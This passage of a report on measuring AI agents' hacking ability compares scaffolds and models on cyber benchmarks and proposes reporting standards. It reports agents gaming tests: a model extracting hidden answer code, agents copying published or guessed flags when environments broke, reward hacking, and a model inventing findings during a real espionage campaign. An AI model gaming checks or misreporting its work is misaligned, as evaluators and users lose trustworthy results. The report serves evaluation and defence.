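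Changing the model in the simplest design raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator did not raise it further, but the agent succeeded more consistently and cost a third less. Counting only the tasks solved at least once would miss this benefit. However, the fullest design took about 15 minutes per task instead of less than 6.

Bouchari and colleagues describe Claude Code as level with their best design. It reached 19 in its one run, slightly more than any of their designs averaged. Claude Code used a different model, so this result can't establish whether it is a better scaffold than theirs. It does show that an agent with no security-specific parts can compete with one that specialists designed for security tasks.

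All the stronger systems also failed on the same kinds of task, but some of these failures probably came from the test environment rather than the models. Bouchari and colleagues attribute the failures on cross-site scripting to the lack of a browser, and Codex with GPT-5 solved 72% of XBOW's cross-site scripting tasks in Dhakal and colleagues' setup. When systems share an environment as well as a benchmark, shared failures are not good evidence of a limit in their models.

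### Do scaffolds matter less, or have their useful parts moved?

These results may mean that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Deng and colleagues argue that many older designs make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. With GPT-4o, their five agents scored between 27% and 39%, so the best score was 44% higher than the worst. With GPT-5, they scored between 40% and 49%, and this gap fell to 22.5%.

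The relative gap halved largely because all the scores rose. The absolute gap shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points. When Deng and colleagues later tested four of the agents with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the gap was 11 points, almost as large as with GPT-4o. PentestGPT v2 beat the best of those four by 24 to 31 points in every combination of model and reasoning mode they tried. Extended reasoning widened that lead with Claude Opus 4.5, left it unchanged with GPT-5.2 and narrowed it with Gemini 3 Pro.

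The fall in the architecture residual from 9.6 points for MAPTA to 5.2 for PentestGPT v2 is no better as evidence of a trend, because it compares different scaffolds. The residual also can't exceed the share of tasks that Codex fails. Codex with GPT-5.5 fails only 7.7% of XBOW, so a residual of 9.6 points would be impossible there. As a share of the tasks that Codex failed, the published residuals are nearly equal, at 29% for MAPTA and 26% for PentestGPT v2.

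The other reading is that the useful parts of specialised scaffolds have moved into general agents and model training. The best evidence comes from putting the two studies' results for GPT-5.2 side by side:

| Scaffold with GPT-5.2 | XBOW score |
|---|---|
| AutoPT | 50% |
| PentestGPT | 53% |
| Command line with a simple prompt | 54% |
| VulnBot | 56% |
| PentestAgent | 61% |
| Codex (average of two passes) | 79.8% |
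| PentestGPT v2 | 85% (average 83%) |

Two of the older hacking agents did no better than a bare command line. Codex, which has no security-specific parts, scored about 26 points higher than the command line. Those tests used different copies of the benchmark and different budgets, so the 26-point gap is only approximate, but its size suggests that scaffolds still matter. PentestGPT v2's parts can therefore look very valuable when compared with a bare command line and nearly worthless when compared with Codex.

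Model developers are also adding features to their products that scaffold builders once had to write themselves. Claude Code comes with memory and can start its own sub-agents, although it rarely started any in Bouchari and colleagues' tests. Outside security, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in a harness that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Both functions of the second harness are available as settings in OpenAI's online service. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described their effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

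Such settings are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers them fair in a test if they are available to every user and nobody developed them for that benchmark. By that standard, they are part of what a customer gets with the model, even though they don't change its weights. Training also makes the two contributions harder to separate, because if a developer trains a model to work well in its own coding agent, the model's measured improvement includes its fit with that agent.

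For short web tasks, the evidence better fits the second reading, that a good general scaffold adds a great deal but a specialised one adds little beyond it. Specialised parts may still help on longer attacks. On the simulated company network, Deng and colleagues found that older agents took over at most two of the five machines even with the newest models, while PentestGPT v2 took over three or four. ARTEMIS also outscored Codex with the same model on a live network, though it ran about 30 times as long. Neither result is conclusive, because Deng and colleagues did not run a plain coding agent on their network and Lin and colleagues did not give Codex equal time.

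To settle it, an evaluator would run an older and a newer model in a bare command line, a plain coding agent and a specialised scaffold, all with the same budget and the same copy of each test. If scores varied between passes as much as Codex's did with GPT-5, about seven passes per scaffold would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point residual on XBOW. Detecting a 5-point change in the residual between models would take about 13 passes, because that means comparing four scores instead of two. Model fees need not prevent this on short tasks, since Deng and colleagues estimate that their 10,620 runs cost $2,760.

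## What a test score supports about capability and risk

If an agent breaks into a test machine and the test is sound, the model can do that task with at least one scaffold. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task with the scaffold and budget tested. Even a careful comparison of scaffolds does not prove that the model is incapable, because an attacker could use a scaffold or budget that nobody has tested.

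A single valid success shows that an agent's success rate is above zero, but even repeated failures don't show that the rate is zero. If an agent fails all ten runs, its true success rate in that scaffold could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Evidence from failures can also go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best publicly available models scored near zero on its hardest private tasks until mid-2025, but about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolds and tools.

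### What an argument for inability has to add

METR argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had limited capability. It had already judged that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and run outside human control. It found no change in the new model's architecture, training incentives or access to resources that mattered for those risks, and it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. The argument relied on the earlier judgement and on knowledge of how OpenAI had developed the model, as well as on this measurement.

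An argument from a failed hacking test needs similar support. The evaluator has to show that the test is no harder than the real attack it represents, and that better elicitation would not change the conclusion, including with scaffolds that people build after the model's release. The second requirement amounts to keeping a safety margin:

$$s + e + g < T$$

Here $s$ is the observed score, $e$ is an allowance for chance, $g$ is an allowance for the elicitation gap, and $T$ is the score at which the evaluator would become concerned.

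Suppose an agent with a bare command line solves 35% of a set of web tasks, and the threshold is 60%. Switching to a good general scaffold could close that 25-point gap, since Codex scored about 26 points more than a bare command line with the same model on the XBOW benchmark. A score of 35% with Codex would be stronger evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, because the specialised scaffolds that Dhakal and colleagues examined beat Codex by 10 points or less.

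Past gains are only a rough guide to $g$, so evaluators look for other evidence. They can run several scaffolds and see whether the scores converge, although scaffolds in the same environment may all lack the same tool. They can also check whether the score was still rising at the largest budget, as it was for many models in AISI's tests. They can switch off safety filters to remove refusals, which don't show that a model is incapable. Finally, they can give the agent hints. An agent that fails even after learning where the flaw is probably has a more basic limitation than one that never found it.

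Reading the failed runs can show whether a model lacked the skill being tested or failed for another reason. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the range the following month.

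### Flags without an attack

Scores can also be too high, because an agent may remember a solution, guess the flag or find a shortcut that the task's author did not intend. Palisade checked InterCode-CTF only for memorised flags. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports flags obtained in all three ways.

The study ran D-CIPHER with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, Cybench and two other collections. Each attempt had a $3 spending limit. For every run, software put the planner's and executors' steps in order and found where the flag first appeared. A judge model then checked whether the agent had exploited the target before that point. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged all the runs, so the results would not depend on one judge's preference for its own model family.

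The agents recovered 1,056 flags. With Claude as the judge, and human reviewers deciding the cases where a flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, the flags came from these sources:

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that the agent carried out | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that human reviewers accepted as a derivation | 115 | 10.9% |
| A flag left exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
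| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A guess, a leak or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

Direct exposure was about nine times as common as recall and lookup combined. However, the 1.6% does not measure memorisation in general, because an agent that remembered a published method and carried it out would count as having executed an attack.

Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (The paper reports these figures as percentages, but they match its totals only as percentage points.) This criterion is strict, because working out a flag by reasoning can be a legitimate way to solve a task such as a cipher. If evaluators credited those derivations, the average loss would fall from about 20 points to about 12.

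The correction also changed the ranking of the models. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. On the tasks from the training site Hack The Box, it was −0.06, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Small differences between models on a leaderboard may therefore come from shortcuts rather than skill.

The share of flags backed by neither an attack nor an accepted derivation ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of tasks, to 31.0% on Cybench. Problems with the test environment may explain part of the Cybench figure. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it found the competition organisers' published solution and copied the flag. The median model recovered only 36% of the Cybench flags, whereas GPT-5.5 had solved 94.1% of a nearly identical set in *Beyond Success Rate*.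 A median and a top score aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests some tasks were not working or D-CIPHER limited the models' performance.

A similar problem arose on InterCode-CTF. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, called the task "well-known" and supplied the flag anyway. The evaluator should exclude both runs as invalid. An honest agent would have failed in the same broken environment, and counting that failure as inability would be just as misleading.

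Milner and colleagues also tried to detect shortcuts with a simple keyword search of the command that first revealed the flag. The search was almost useless, flagging 28.2% of the recoveries backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The full analysis was more reliable. Security researchers re-judged 92 runs without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed on 93.5% of the runs it had judged genuine solves and 86.7% of those it had judged to lack a demonstrated exploit.

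### One model with three time horizons

How an evaluator counts shortcuts can affect a time horizon even more than a success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in a ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in that setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

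The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The way cheating is scored affects ordinary success rates much less than it affects the time horizon. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is more sensitive because it depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

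None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly. Discarding those attempts can make the score too low or too high, depending on whether the agent cheated more on tasks it could have solved or on tasks it couldn't. Counting cheating as success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to test.

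The distinction is less clear in hacking, where finding an unintended weakness is often part of the job. An agent that breaks into the grading program has shown hacking ability, but it has not shown that it can break into the intended target. Reporting the two kinds of success separately preserves both facts. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the scaffold may affect whether a score is valid as well as how high it is.

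METR did not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

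### Partial credit and targets without planted flaws

An agent that nearly completes an attack gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that never gets started. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress on ten vulnerable virtual machines. Each machine has checkpoints taken from published solutions, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. After each run, one language model summarised the log, and another judged which checkpoints the agent had reached.

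The best of the ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent took full control of any machine, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between the models. The researchers excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so the 35% does not represent the best models of 2026.

Checkpoints also measure progress along a particular route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose machines with a single solution path, but on a target with several paths, an agent that found a different one might receive little credit. Checkpoints vary in difficulty too, so an agent that has reached 90% of them may still be far from finishing.

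Evaluators can't base checkpoints on a known solution when nobody has one in advance. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes such a benchmark, built from real phones, networks, databases and other software with their normal defences. The evaluator doesn't plant any flaws or tell the agent where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal, and the agent's starting position, tools and budget. The agent proves it has reached the goal by recovering a hidden value, so the grading doesn't depend on the route it took.

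Irregular estimates a challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, using features such as the complexity of the system, the strength of its defences and how closely security researchers have already examined it. It revises the estimate after seeing what the models achieve. It also places markers in the system to detect partial progress. For example, a marker can be an app with a unique name installed on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to discover which other apps are on the phone, so an agent that mentions the name has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal.

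FrontierCyber does not use planted flaws, which makes its challenges more realistic and reduces the problem of memorised solutions. Planted flaws have a known difficulty, which narrows what a success or a failure can mean. Without them, failures are harder to interpret, because there may be no practical way to reach the goal from the agent's starting point. Irregular therefore judges a model by its results across the whole set of challenges.

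Real targets also change. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* notes that a secret flaw can become public from one week to the next, so a test of discovery becomes a test on a known flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only if they attempted the same version of the benchmark at the same time. It reports that models have solved some challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and it plans to publish detailed results.

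### Whose scaffold to test

The right scaffold depends on whose abilities the evaluator wants to estimate. Two RAND studies used AI in different ways on the same hacking challenges, and their results differed greatly.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks, half of them with access to AI models. The difference in success between the two groups, called uplift, was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

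A lack of statistical significance does not show that AI had no effect. If there were equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each comparison within a skill level had about 40 people per group. With groups that small, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 20 points. Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI access. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

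In the second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened minimally, to deal with frozen processes.

| | Human trial | Retest with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
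| Form of AI access | Chatbots | Claude Code |
| Who carried out the attack | Participants, with up to eight hours | The agent, with minimal supervision |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Main result | Little significant uplift | Every challenge solved |

Between the trial and the retest, the scaffold, the models and the amount of work left to people all changed. The outcome measure changed too, from an estimate of how much AI helped people to a record of whether an agent could finish the task. To isolate the effect of the scaffold, RAND would have had to run the 2025 models in Claude Code or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

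Another complication in the retest was that one model used progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. So at least one of its successes was not independent of earlier attempts. It would be useful to know how many challenges this affected.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without security expertise. The retest makes this plausible, but RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves. A novice might not notice a frozen process, or might give up after a refusal. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to give the agent to novices and compare them with a control group.

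More capable attackers can build their own scaffolds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group relied mainly on standard open-source security tools. It wrote its own software to connect these tools to the model, keep track of the attack between sessions, and move the work from one phase to the next.

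Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it calculated this share, so the figure is best treated as approximate. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check them. In most tests, a grading program does this checking for the agent, so a high score may not reflect work that a real attacker would have to do.

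*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score, although many medium-risk accounts used about the same number of attack techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein conclude that scaffolds will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

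The evidence for that prediction is weak because it rests mainly on one group and on a risk score that Anthropic designed, and the sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues also found that an account's risk score did not depend on whether its owner used the chat interface, the programming interface or Claude Code. But the 80% is a good reason to test plain coding agents, since many attackers already use them.

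An evaluator should therefore test at least two set-ups. Testing a plain coding agent with a modest budget indicates what many people could do if they got past the model's safeguards. To estimate what a well-funded group with skilled programmers could do, the evaluator needs the best scaffold available and a much larger budget.

### From a score to a risk threshold

A valid success on a test does not prove that an attack would succeed in the real world. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), AISI reports testing both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or help from a person could improve the results.

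These scores are a lower bound on what the models can do on that range, not on what they could do to any company. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Help Net Security reports that the software also lacked updates released since September 2026. These conditions could make the range easier to attack than a well-run company.

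Other differences make the range harder to attack than many real networks. It contained no neglected old systems and no real users to deceive. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the range may be more secure than many companies' networks. He adds that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

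The risk also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much damage a successful attack does. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but was released without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to read a benchmark score as a forecast of harm. It is weaker evidence that the capabilities are harmless, because safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not yet have learned to use the model well.

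A risk threshold can reflect such differences only if evaluators say how they ran the test, and published accounts vary in what they include. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI gives the number of runs and the token limits. For Zero Energy it also gives typical costs and running times, states that the safeguards were off, and lists the missing defences.

For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version called "railfree", presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. Such support can reduce the elicitation gap, because outside testers don't have to work out how to run the model well. METR names its own scaffold in its post but gives no token budget.

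OpenAI says on its launch page for GPT-5.6 that it tested the models and their safeguards with human red-teamers, who try to get past the safeguards, and with large-scale automated testing. Results with safeguards on help a developer decide whether to release a model to the public, but judging what someone could do after stealing or jailbreaking the model requires results with safeguards off.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, includes a note on reward hacking in its tests of the model's autonomy. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The note matters because, as METR's three time horizons show, the treatment of shortcuts could decide whether a model appears to cross a threshold.

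To let readers judge what a score supports, a report should state at least:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, whether safeguards were on, and how many runs ended in refusals;
- the scaffold and its version, including the prompts, tools, operating system and internet access;
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money for each attempt, and whether the score was still rising at the limit;
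- what the agent knew about the target, and any credentials or network access it had at the start;
- the number of attempts at each task, the success rate per attempt, and the share of tasks solved at least once;
- how the evaluator confirmed successes, and the score with shortcuts both included and excluded;
- the causes of failed runs, with faults in the test environment listed separately;
- the score of a plain coding agent with the same model and budget, and any other attempts at elicitation;
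- which defences were present, which were missing, and any known faults that made the test easier or harder;
- the kind of attacker that the set-up represents, and the allowance for better elicitation in any claim that the model falls below a threshold.
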